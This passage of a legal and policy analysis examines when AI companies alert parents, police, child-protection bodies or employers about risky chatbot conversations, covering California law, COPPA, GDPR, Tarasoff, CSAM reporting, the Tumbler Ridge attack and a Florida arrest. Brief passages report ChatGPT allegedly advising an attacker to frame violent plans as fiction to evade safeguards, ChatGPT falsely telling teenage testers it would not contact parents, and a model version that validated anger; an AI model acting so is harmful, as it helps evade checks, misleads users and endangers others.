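A company that wants to notify parents has to judge whether doing so would endanger the child, and the law provides no method for this. A reviewer usually has only the flagged messages. The company could first ask the child whether an alert would put her in danger. It has to tell her that it is notifying her parent anyway, and asking would give her the say that children in the study by Wen and colleagues wanted. Some teenagers would invent a danger at home to prevent an alert, but the company could still give them the crisis line, which is enough to comply with the law.

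A later section, on what happens after a child has been hurt, does not include the exception. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves "based on" conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if it has not already done so, limited only by "if practicable". This duty is not restricted to linked accounts, and the company does not have to tell the child. An invented 14-year-old in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests feared her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The law would excuse a company from notifying him before she hurt herself. Afterwards, if the section covered her case, the company would have to argue that notifying him was not practicable. A court might well accept that argument, but the text is unclear.

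### What the notice may contain

The final law does not require a notice to state the kind of danger, its severity or the time of the conversation, and it does not expressly forbid quoting the child. OpenAI's current email and a full transcript could both count as "a notification".

However, another section may prohibit companies from sending parents the transcript. Except where the law authorises it, a company may share a child's personal information only as far as necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting user safety. A mother who needs to know that her daughter may be suicidal rarely needs to read what her daughter wrote about a friend. On this reading, a company would need a reason for each detail it added to an alert. No court has tested this reading yet, and a company could argue that the duty to notify parents already authorises a fuller message.

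The law also affects how a company detects danger. By default, a chatbot may not use a child's past conversations in later ones, and only a parent can change that setting. Taken literally, this rule would prevent the software from noticing a pattern that develops over weeks. The definition therefore exempts information necessary to ensure the child's safety, so OpenAI could probably still keep its "safety summaries", which are short notes on earlier warning signs.

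### Other states and Congress

Most state laws already in force direct help to the user instead of the parent. California's earlier chatbot law, SB 243, requires companies to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains. New York has required similar referrals from AI companions since November 2025. An Oregon law requires companion platforms to detect signs of suicidal thinking and immediately connect users to services such as 988, according to *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026) from Lines for Life, a crisis-support charity that campaigned for the law.

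A referral avoids most of the problems in this section. It discloses nothing to the family, it works for teenagers who have no linked parent, and a false alarm does little harm. But it only helps if the teenager uses it. A teenager who has decided to die may ignore the number, and nobody at home will know about the danger.

The CHAT Act, which Senator Jon Husted introduced in Congress in September 2025, would go much further than California. A minor would need an account linked to a parent's, and the company would have to inform the parent immediately of any interaction involving suicidal ideation, even without an imminent threat. This deadline would leave little time for human review, which raised the share of correct alerts from 12% to 71% in the earlier worked example. A company could therefore send parents many more false alarms.

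The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, which supports stronger parental control, argues that parents can currently either block AI entirely or allow it and lose sight of what their children encounter. It describes a Texas family who had banned social media at home and blocked apps with an age rating above 12+. Their autistic son was able to download Character.AI at 15 because Apple's App Store rated it 12+. The institute acknowledges that some parents want to hear only about self-harm or something equally serious, and an alert that withholds what the child said would suit them.

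State attorneys general have asked for something less specific than either approach. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to AI companies asking them to publish a protocol on whether and when they would report conversations about self-harm, violence or illegal drugs to parents, mental-health professionals or the police. If the protocol were short enough, a teenager could read it before deciding what to write.

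### When a parent can ask for the conversation

A parent who receives an alert that omits the child's words may have a legal right to obtain them another way. In the United States, the clearest right comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and the federal rule that implements it. The rule applies to companies whose services are aimed at children under 13, or that actually know a user is under 13. These companies must let a parent review the personal information they have collected from the child, which would normally include chat messages stored under the child's account.

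COPPA requires a company to check that a person asking for a child's information is the parent, but it has no exception for a parent who might react violently. It also protects the company from liability if it discloses the information in good faith and follows reasonable procedures. An alert that withholds what an 11-year-old said may therefore only delay its disclosure to the parent. This affects Gemini, which Google lets parents open to children under 13, more than ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer to them.

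California's new law could extend a similar right to the parents of older teenagers. Once a company has notified a parent of an imminent threat, it must keep any conversation that indicates serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years in an exportable form. It may not delete the child's account while it holds that record. The same section preserves a parent's right to request the child's data under the state's general privacy law, which gives the company 45 days to reply, and sometimes longer. A mother could therefore receive an alert in July that omitted her 15-year-old daughter's words, and then receive the words themselves in September. The new law does not specify what the company should do if the daughter objects.

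The duty to keep records does not apply if the company only connected the child to a crisis line, unless it also knows that she died or seriously harmed herself. Sending an alert can therefore create a longer-lasting record than not sending one. The record would help anyone who later checked whether the alert was right, but a parent could also request it for as long as it was kept.

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), children, like adults, have the right to ask a company for a copy of their personal data and for information about who has received it. A parent can sometimes exercise this right on the child's behalf, depending on national law and the child's maturity. Scottish law presumes that a child of 12 is mature enough to exercise it. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office advises that, when deciding whether to answer a parent, companies consider the child's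 views, any duty of confidence, and what might happen if the parent saw the data, particularly if there are allegations of abuse.

The daughter could also use this right to check the alert. She could ask for the flag, any score stored with it and the notice sent to her mother. If the software had misread her play about a suicide, she could show her mother these records and choose whether to include the script. A controlling parent might pressure her into requesting the records and handing them over, and no access rule can fully prevent that.

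### Telling the child about the alerts

The UK's Children's Code sets standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use. If a service lets a parent monitor a child's activity, it must "provide an obvious sign to the child when they are being monitored". The company should also explain its parental controls in terms suited to the child's age. The regulator takes the code into account when it decides whether a company has complied with data-protection law.

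Meta already offers its chatbot alerts in the UK, and it planned to extend them to supervising parents worldwide by the end of 2026. The code does not specifically mention alerts that omit the child's messages. But software that checks every conversation and may contact a parent looks much like monitoring, whatever the parent sees. A setting the teenager accepted a year earlier would probably not be an obvious sign of monitoring. If ChatGPT wrongly told a British teenager that it would not contact her parents, as it told testers in California, that would be hard to reconcile with the standard.

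The warning that California requires can be accurate and still mislead. Companies must tell teenagers with linked accounts that a parent may be notified if the chatbot detects "potential risks" to their safety or well-being. But the duty to act begins only at an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, which is much narrower. A boy who wants to ask about alcohol could conclude that his parents would hear about it, and not ask. A company could make this less likely by listing the topics that lead to an alert and giving examples of topics that do not.

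Even a precise warning will deter some teenagers. In the trial by Ford and colleagues, the share of students who would return to a doctor was ten percentage points lower when the doctor's promise of confidentiality had exceptions than when it was complete. One practitioner told Cha and colleagues that when a chatbot tells children school staff must report abuse, the statement is true but would probably scare a child out of seeking help. Keeping the exception secret might avoid that at first, but a teenager would learn from the first alert that the promise had been false, and she might tell her friends.

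### When the category is itself sensitive

European law gives extra protection to certain kinds of personal data, including data about health and sexual orientation. A 2022 ruling by the EU's highest court, in case C-184/20, makes it unlikely that a company could avoid those rules by leaving everything the teenager said out of an alert.

The case concerned the head of a publicly funded environmental body in Lithuania, who had not filed a declaration of private interests. The country's ethics commission would have published parts of the declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive by itself, but a reader could deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The court held that publishing data from which people can deduce a sensitive fact counts as processing sensitive data.

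An alert containing the word "self-harm" is an easier case because it refers directly to the teenager's health. The ruling matters more for an alert that omits the category. Meta's chatbot alerts cover only suicide and self-harm, so a parent who knows this would learn the same thing from a notice that read only "we are concerned about your teenager's safety." Omitting the category would protect the teenager only if the company used the same wording for several kinds of danger, including some unrelated to health.

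A notice that wrongly suggests a boy is suicidal would probably still be sensitive data about him. In a 2023 case about Meta's use of personal data, the court held that the special rules apply whether or not the information revealed is correct.

A company that processes such data needs a specific legal ground. Explicit consent is one, but a teenager who accepts a link because her father insists has not really consented freely. Another ground covers emergencies, but only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. UK law has a more suitable ground, which allows a company to process the data without consent to protect someone under 18 from harm, if asking for consent would undermine the protection and there is a substantial public interest. The processing must still be necessary, and a company can justify telling a parent "self-harm, last night" much more easily than sending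 the whole conversation.

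## Reports to police and child-protection bodies

A police officer who receives an alert can enter a home or take someone to hospital against their will, and a child-protection officer can begin proceedings to remove a child. An AI company that warns either of them about a user usually does so by choice. The oldest reporting duties apply to therapists, doctors and teachers, who have normally met the person they report.

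### The duty to protect after Tarasoff

In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned him, thought he was rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

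Her family sued the university. In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that a mental-health professional with good reason to believe a client seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person (Fortune, 2026). Those steps can include warning the person or telling the police. The court added that the therapist should do this discreetly and preserve the patient's privacy as far as preventing the danger allows. The reasoning behind a content-free alert is similar, but a warning is of little use to a potential victim unless it names the person she should avoid.

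The campus police misjudged the man even though they had a letter from the psychologist and had talked to him themselves. A content-free alert would have given them much less information.

In the Lawfare article *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) counts 29 states where therapists must warn or protect potential victims, 17 where they may, and four that recognise neither a duty nor a permission to do so. California's duty, which dates from 1985, applies only when a patient has told the therapist about a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist meets it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

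These laws cover mental-health professionals. An AI company is not one, even if people use its chatbot as a therapist, so the duty would apply to it only if a legislature extended the law or a court recognised a similar duty in a negligence case.

### Whether AI companies should have the same duty

Fortune gives the basic argument for extending the duty. If someone has special knowledge of a serious threat and can easily do something about it, the law may require them to act, and AI companies learn about threats that nobody else hears about. Companies such as OpenAI already have staff who read flagged conversations and decide whether to call the police. A legal duty would let a court examine those decisions against a public standard. Lior thinks it would also give some clarity to companies, which do not know what they are liable for.

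The main argument against it is that a company's reviewer knows much less than a therapist. A therapist can ask a patient what he meant, see him again next week and offer treatment, while a reviewer reads a few messages from a stranger and usually cannot ask anything.

Having so many users also leads to far more errors. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which produces 900 correct flags and about a million false ones. If reviewers pass 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, as in the earlier example about suicide, the police receive 810 correct reports and 50,000 false ones. Fewer than 2% of the reports are correct. To raise that share to 45%, reviewers would have to reject 99.9% of the false flags. These rates are invented, but serious violence is so rare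 that any realistic figures would create a similar problem.

A duty could also make people less willing to talk. Justice William Clark, who dissented in Tarasoff, predicted that patients would avoid treatment or hold back, and that more violence would follow. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) by comparing states that adopted such laws at different times. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. This is one study of a rare event, and states differ in many other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that a duty to warn saves lives.

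A company that can be punished for staying silent but not for a mistaken report will report too much. An opinion article in The Epoch Times makes this argument about a Canadian bill, C-34, predicting that unclear duties and large fines will push companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police.

A narrow duty would avoid some of these problems. It could apply only after a reviewer has read the messages, believes the threat is serious and can tell who is in danger, which is roughly what California requires of therapists. It would not require a company to search for threats. But it would miss anyone who plans an attack without naming a target, and many people who write to a chatbot about violence may never name one. A California bill, the PAUSE Act, has a broader trigger. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, it would require companion chatbots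 to have a system for responding to "credible crisis expressions", statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others.

### Professionals who must report child abuse

Every US state requires certain professionals, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected child abuse. California's list has dozens of occupations, but a reviewer who reads a 12-year-old's account of being beaten at home does not clearly belong to any of them. The list includes "commercial computer technicians", who service computers for a fee, but their duty concerns sexual images of children, and California treats an online service as complying if it follows the federal rules on such images.

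Some states, including Texas and New Jersey, require any person with reasonable cause to believe that a child has been abused to report it. A reviewer working in Texas could therefore have a personal duty to report what she reads, whatever her employer's policy is. A flag that nobody has looked at would probably not create such a duty, because software is not a person.

An alert without content would rarely satisfy these laws. In California, the reporter must phone the authorities as soon as practicable, send a written report within 36 hours, and include the information that led to the suspicion. "Our system detected possible child abuse" would not meet that last requirement. A summary of what the child said might, so a transcript may not be necessary.

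Extending the reporting duty to AI companies could help a child who has told only a chatbot that a parent is hurting her, because an agency could respond without informing that parent. However, Egal and Taskin expect software sensitive enough to notice real abuse to raise a large number of false flags. Unnecessary investigations can frighten families and would leave the agency less time for other children.

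### What a report about abuse images must contain

US law is stricter about images and videos of child sexual abuse, known as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, an online service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. The law defines these services, which it calls "providers", as companies that carry people's communications or store and process their data, not as companies that run AI models.

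The duty begins when a company has actual knowledge of facts that suggest an apparent offence involving CSAM. Since 2024 it has also covered child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child into sexual activity, which can take place entirely in text. The company must report as soon as reasonably possible. If it learns only that someone may be planning such an offence, reporting is optional. The duty does not require the company to scan for offences.

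The mandatory part of a report is short. The company must give its own contact details and report the facts or circumstances it knows about. The law then lists more useful details, which a company may include "at the sole discretion of the provider":

- who was involved, such as an email or IP address;
- when and how the material was uploaded or received;
- where the person may be;
- the images themselves;
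- the complete communication that contained them.

A company can comply with the law while leaving out almost everything an investigator needs. A large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that, but the law sets no comparable fine for a report that is too vague to use.

### Amazon's million reports

In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports about material in data collected to train its AI models. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the "vast majority" from Amazon. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, puts the 2024 total at 67,000.

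Child-safety officials complained that Amazon had not told them where the material came from, which could prevent the police from finding offenders or victims. Amazon replied that when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, it had warned NCMEC that it would not have enough information to make the reports actionable. Its spokesperson added that safeguards for training data could not provide the same detail as tools on consumer services. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the spokesperson did not explain why the company lacked the information. The Star also reported that Amazon helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board.

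The bare label "AI" had already misled people. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes how journalists took the rising number of AI-related reports as evidence that people were generating abuse images with AI. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. The label covered both pictures made by an AI system and pictures found while building one, and readers assumed the first, more alarming meaning.

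Most of the reports also turned out to be wrong. Amazon said in its transparency report for 2025 that people had since reviewed all 1,098,047 reports about training data and confirmed 4,376, or about one in 251. The company retracted the other 1,093,671. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, who had asked about the reports, Amazon (2026) said it had also given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed material where it had them, and had added filters to reduce false alarms.

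Amazon scanned "billions" of items, so the software's error rate may have been very low. If it scanned two billion, the software wrongly flagged about one in 1,800, but abuse images were so much rarer than these errors that 99.6% of its reports were false. Amazon's photo-storage service, which has human reviewers check its matches, reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in the same year. A person named in one of the software's false reports could have faced a police investigation. But the software's reports came from the public web and gave investigators little to pursue, which in this case probably protected innocent people.

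### Images that no employee had opened

Even when a company attaches the files, the police may not be allowed to open them. In United States v. Wilson (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered four images a man had attached to emails.

Google's software had computed a code called a hash from each of the four images, and all four hashes matched those of images that Google employees had previously identified as CSAM. Google sent the files to NCMEC labeled as showing a young child in a sex act, but none of its employees had opened this man's attachments. NCMEC forwarded the files to the police without opening them either. An officer opened them without a warrant, described what he saw in an application to search the man's email account and home, and found more CSAM.

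The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. Under the private search doctrine, if a company has already looked through someone's files, the police can look at the same files without a warrant, because the company's search ended the person's privacy in them. But the police cannot search further than the company did.

The court rejected the government's argument that the officer had merely confirmed what Google already knew, for two reasons. The officer learned much more than he could have from the label, including exactly what each picture showed, and he used those details to get a warrant. He also looked at files that nobody at Google had opened. An employee had once viewed a matching image, but it came from another person's account, and viewing it did not remove this man's privacy in his own email. The court threw out the evidence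 and the conviction.

Other courts have reached different conclusions about much the same facts.

| Court | Case | Could police open unviewed matches without a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | United States v. Reddick (2018) | Yes. Opening the files only confirmed what the match had shown |
| Sixth Circuit | United States v. Miller (2020) | Yes. The match made it virtually certain what the files were |
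| California Court of Appeal | People v. Wilson (2020) | Yes, in a state prosecution of the same man over the same images |
| Ninth Circuit | United States v. Wilson (2021) | No |
| Second Circuit | United States v. Maher (2024) | No, but the evidence was allowed because the police had acted in good faith |

The courts disagree partly about how reliable a hash is. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits treated a match as nearly equivalent to seeing the picture. The Ninth Circuit was more sceptical, partly because the government had offered little evidence about how Google's matching worked. Amazon's retractions suggest that the Ninth Circuit's caution was sensible, since a company can set its matching so loosely that most matches are wrong. A later section describes cryptographic methods for matching images without revealing those that do not match.

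NCMEC may face the same limits as the police. In United States v. Ackerman (2016), the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC acts as part of the government, or on its behalf, when it opens reported emails.

A classifier's flag on a chat is much weaker evidence than a hash match because it is a judgment about what words mean. In the earlier example, only 12% of such flags were correct. Even under the reasoning in Miller, the police probably could not lawfully read a flagged conversation that nobody at the company had read. If a reviewer has read certain messages, the police have a better argument for reading those messages, but not the rest of the account. Human review affects both what the police may lawfully read and how many false alarms they receive.

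The police can ask a judge for a warrant instead, but a content-free alert would give the judge little evidence. In Illinois v. Gates (1983), the US Supreme Court held that a judge needs facts and cannot rely on somebody's bare conclusion that there is reason to search. An alert that reads "Violence, severe" gives only a conclusion. A reviewer's written description of the messages and why they seemed credible might be enough. The company could then withhold the transcript until a judge had decided whether the police should have it.

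### Telling the police in an emergency

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars the online services it covers from disclosing the contents of messages unless the user consents, there is a warrant or another exception applies. Under the emergency exception, a company may give a government body the communications "relating to the emergency" if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay.

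The exception permits disclosure but does not require it. It covers suicide as well as attacks, since "any person" includes the user. It also limits how much a company can send. If a man writes about shooting his manager, the company could send those messages but not his questions from last month about a rash, which do not relate to the emergency.

Whether the Act covers chatbots is disputed. One of the two kinds of service it protects carries messages between people, as email does. A ChatGPT user writes to the company's own software, so a court could treat OpenAI as the recipient of the message rather than its carrier. In Crowley v. CyberSource (2001), a federal court in California held that Amazon did not provide a communication service merely because customers could send it messages.

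The other kind of service stores or processes data for its customers, which describes a chatbot better. But the Act protects the contents only if the company isn't allowed to use them for anything except storage and processing. Conversations might not qualify if the chatbot's terms let the company train new models on them. The case for protection would be stronger for conversations on a business account that forbids training. So the Act could protect employees who use business accounts, while teenagers and other consumers would have to rely on privacy policies and state law.

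The same two categories determine which companies have to report to NCMEC. If a company successfully argued that the privacy rules don't cover its chatbot, it would also weaken the case that it must report CSAM from the chatbot.

### Whether a label counts as content

An alert that leaves out the user's words may still fall under these rules. The Act borrows its definition of "contents" from federal wiretap law, where the term includes any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message. The time of a message and the account it came from are not contents. But a label such as "threat of violence" describes what the message meant, which the company could know only by analysing the words. There seems to be no ruling on safety labels, but they fit the definition quite naturally.

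A company could try to avoid this by telling the police only that it is concerned about an account, without naming the category. But if it contacts the police only about violence, they will know the category anyway.

Whether a label counts as contents matters less for the police than for other recipients. The Act has emergency exceptions for both contents and other records, with almost the same test, so a company in a real emergency can send the police a label either way. But a company may give records, not contents, to a private person, so if a label counts as contents, the company would need consent or another exception before sending one to an employer or a trusted contact. Trusted Contact has a simple solution, since the user agrees to the alerts when enrolling.

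### Europe asks for all relevant information

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities in the country concerned when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The service must also provide "all relevant information available". According to the law's introduction, this can include the content itself, the time it was posted, the reasons for the suspicion, and whatever is needed to identify and locate the user.

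In the United States, a company decides whether to warn the police about a planned shooting and how much to tell them. Article 18 requires companies to report such a threat and to include the relevant information they have. An alert that gave only a category would breach the article if the company had relevant messages. The threshold for reporting is also lower than the one OpenAI uses for police referrals, because a company can suspect that a crime is likely without seeing credible and imminent planning.

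Article 18 covers only "relevant" information, so some of what a user wrote is still protected. For example, a threat against a school does not make a user's questions about her divorce relevant. The law also does not require companies to monitor everything users write. Article 18 applies only to crimes, so it would not normally cover a user who threatens only himself.

It is unclear how far the duty applies to chatbots. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. A chatbot that saves conversations does that, but it also writes its own side of each conversation, which lawmakers in 2022 had little reason to consider.

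### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the company had considered alerting the police but had not done so.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the attack. An automated system detected the account, and reviewers then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" required for a referral.

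The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT, because she had a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered the account only after her name became public.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack even when there is a risk of one. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O’Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the account. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and a periodic review of the thresholds at which the software flags violence.

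It is unclear what a referral would have achieved. The attack came about eight months after the ban, and OpenAI has not said that the messages it saw in June mentioned a school or a date. If it had sent only "violence, serious" and a name, the police would have had grounds to talk to her but little else. They would have needed the messages to tell whether she was describing a plan or a story. According to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says* (2026), Mother Jones has since reported that ChatGPT advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards. If so, a reviewer might have found it harder to recognise a threat.

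Victims are now asking courts to decide whether OpenAI had a duty to act. The parents of a critically wounded girl sued in March. In September, people who were at the school filed thirty complaints in San Francisco accusing OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). The plaintiffs, who include teachers, students and a principal, allege a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*, 2026).

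British Columbia has also sued OpenAI. In *British Columbia is suing OpenAI*, a lawyer who writes as kylaleelawyer points out that Canadian law already recognises a duty to warn for someone who creates or controls a source of danger. No Canadian court has decided whether that duty applies to a technology company that identified a user as a threat, or whether a missing warning caused the harm.

### Canada's bill

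The Canadian government's main response is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which it introduced in June 2026. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously harm someone, a regulated chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this provision "almost certainly a direct response" to Tumbler Ridge.

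However, the bill does not require anyone to tell the police. According to the text published by the Parliament of Canada, a company must give the new regulator its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and report how many notifications it made, to which agencies, and in what circumstances. The public version must omit the circumstances. The government could add further measures for emergencies by regulation. But as first introduced, the bill would have allowed OpenAI to handle the June 2025 account as it did, as long as it disclosed its criteria and ChatGPT had directed the user to a crisis service.

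A crisis service might help someone who is frightened by her own thoughts, but it seems less likely to stop someone who has decided to attack and can close the chat window.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants changes to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor quoted by The Canadian Press, thinks the changes are unnecessary because existing offences and the duties in Bill C-34 would be enough for prosecutors. The bill was still in committee on 5 December, and MediaPolicy.ca expected members to consider amendments in the new year (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

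KevinMD's *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) accepts that serious threats can outweigh confidentiality, as they do in health care, but argues that focusing solely on a duty to report would be a mistake. It cites OpenAI's admission that one version of its model had been validating doubts and fuelling anger. Fixing such a model may prevent some threats from developing.

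### The Florida arrest

Anthropic made the opposite decision in a case that became public at the end of September 2026. According to the arrest report, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that software flagged the statements and that a human review team read them and reported them to the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. She later said that she uses AI like a diary, according to the sheriff.

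| | Tumbler Ridge | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What reviewers saw | Conversations about gun violence | An alleged threat against a named sheriff's office, and a mention of a new gun |
| Decision | Ban the account, no referral | Report to the police |
| What followed | An attack about eight months later | A felony charge four days after the first message |

The alleged threat in Florida named a target and was followed by talk of a weapon, so it would probably have met OpenAI's old standard as well as its new one. The two cases are therefore little help in deciding where to set the threshold between those standards. Their outcomes are also hard to compare, because a massacre followed when OpenAI made no report, but nobody can know whether the woman in Florida would have hurt anyone. If she was only venting, the report was a false alarm and she was charged with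 a felony over it.

The arrest report describes what she allegedly wrote and when, so Anthropic presumably gave the police her words or a close description of them. Without those, deputies would have gone to the home of a possibly armed woman knowing only that software and a reviewer had flagged her as dangerous. They would also have had little basis for a charge. But details that help the police assess a threat can also be used as evidence against the person who wrote them, even if she thought she was writing in private.

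Her case may depend on that last point. The Florida law covers only threats made in a way that lets another person view them, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). Her lawyer could argue that a diary entry to a chatbot has no audience. Prosecutors could reply that Anthropic's reviewers were able to read it and did. If a court accepted that reply, the review meant to protect users from false alarms would help make their private messages a crime.

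Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share data with the police when it believes this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act does not cover property. TechSpot describes a narrower company statement, limited to death or serious physical injury, which matches the Act more closely. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two reports that Anthropic made to the police within six weeks and complains that the company has published no threshold for either.

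### Sending help to someone who may be suicidal

Reports about suicide are more common, and they need to include less of what the user said. Meta made more than 19,000 emergency referrals in a year, or about 52 a day worldwide. These concerned posts on Facebook and Instagram, which other people can often see, so they are an imperfect guide to what would happen with private chats.

An ambulance crew needs to know where the person is, how recent the message was and whether it mentioned a method or a weapon, but not why the person is unhappy. A company could send those facts without quoting the user, and give the dispatcher the phone number of a reviewer who can answer questions. The address is both the most useful item and the most intrusive, because it lets responders go to the user's home.

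Meta has not published how many of the people it referred were in danger. If 71% were, as in the earlier hypothetical example, about 5,500 of the visits would have been unnecessary. Chatbots could raise these numbers sharply. If OpenAI referred only 1% of the 1.5 million people a week in the earlier estimate to the emergency services, it would make 15,000 referrals a week and pass Meta's annual total in nine days.

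## Alerts to employers and to companies that build on an AI model

Employers received conclusions without the evidence long before chatbots existed. Suppose a construction firm sends a crane driver to an occupational physician, a doctor who specialises in health at work. She finds that he has epilepsy and sends the firm a certificate that reads "unfit for work at height" and does not mention the epilepsy.

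In 1985 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, recommended that doctors who examine workers facing a particular hazard send written conclusions to both the worker and the employer. These should leave out all medical information. The conclusion is usually "fit", "unfit" or "fit with limits", such as no night shifts.

A chatbot alert such as "Self-harm, serious" names the problem without saying how to respond, whereas a medical certificate can list only the change the employer needs to make, such as "No night shifts." A manager who reads the certificate may still guess at the diagnosis, but has less to hold against the employee when next considering them for promotion.

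In France, either the worker or the employer can challenge the medical verdict before an employment tribunal within 15 days. An employer that doubts the medical grounds can have them checked without reading them, by appointing a doctor to receive them on its behalf, and the worker is told. An employer that doubted a chatbot alert could likewise appoint a clinician to read the messages.

### The medical review officer

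American transport companies must test truck drivers, pilots and others in safety-sensitive jobs for drugs. The laboratory sends its results to a medical review officer, a doctor whom federal rules describe as an independent and impartial gatekeeper.

If the laboratory reports a positive result, the officer must try to speak to the worker before telling the employer. If the officer confirms that the worker has a prescription that explains the result, the officer reports the test as negative, and the employer never learns that the laboratory's result was positive. Otherwise the officer reports a positive result and names the drug, but not the amount. Without a federal waiver, the employer may not take the worker off the job based on the laboratory's report alone.

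The worker then has 72 hours to ask for a second laboratory to test the other half of the sample. If the second test does not confirm the first result, the officer cancels it. The first laboratory must keep a positive sample frozen for at least a year, so the evidence is still available after the decision.

As an exception to this privacy, the officer must report any condition or medicine they learn of that makes the worker a significant safety risk, even when the drug test is negative. The officer must warn the worker of this before asking any medical questions.

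OpenAI's reviewers also check a machine's result before passing it on, but they don't interview the user. A medical review officer would have asked the girl with the self-harm alert whether she was writing a play. In the earlier worked example, reviewers sent 1,714 alerts a week per million users. Interviewing each of those users for ten minutes would take 286 hours a week, or about seven full-time jobs. Some of the users would also be in too much danger to wait. An alert to an employer is seldom that urgent, and someone could lose a job because of a mistake, so there is a stronger case for interviewing the user first.

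### What disability law protects

The Americans with Disabilities Act lets an employer obtain medical information in some circumstances but restricts who inside the company can see it. The employer must keep this information in a separate confidential file. A supervisor may learn about necessary limits on the employee's work and any adjustments the employee needs, but usually not the condition behind them.

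These rules may not cover everything an employer finds out. In EEOC v. Thrivent Financial (2012), a man missed work, and a manager emailed to ask where he was. He replied by describing his severe migraines. His supervisor later mentioned them to someone who called for a reference. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the confidentiality rule did not apply because the manager's email was not a medical inquiry.

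By that reasoning, an employer that learned of an employee's depression while looking for leaked documents might have no duty under the Act to keep it confidential. Using software to look for self-harm would be much more like a medical inquiry. There seems to be no ruling on either situation.

The Act also limits what an employer can do with an alert. Before excluding someone with a disability as a danger, the employer must assess that person individually, using medical knowledge or other objective evidence to judge how severe, likely and imminent the harm is. An alert that gives only a category and a severity would not be enough, though it might justify a conversation or an offer of support. An occupational physician would be a safer recipient for the alert than a line manager.

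### Monitoring that hides the name

Most employers that monitor messages use their own software and can read what it finds. Microsoft Purview, a widely used set of compliance tools, protects employees by hiding their identities.

One of its tools, Insider Risk Management, looks for signs such as an employee copying files before leaving the company, and can also look for risky use of AI. By default it replaces each name with a random pseudonym. Investigators can open the files and emails connected with an alert while seeing only the pseudonym. An administrator can turn the setting off, which reveals the names in both past and new alerts. The pseudonyms also do not carry over when a company exports alerts to other software.

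Another tool, Communication Compliance, checks email, workplace chat and prompts to Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for content such as threats and harassment. Its analysts see pseudonyms, but its investigators always see real names and can read the messages.

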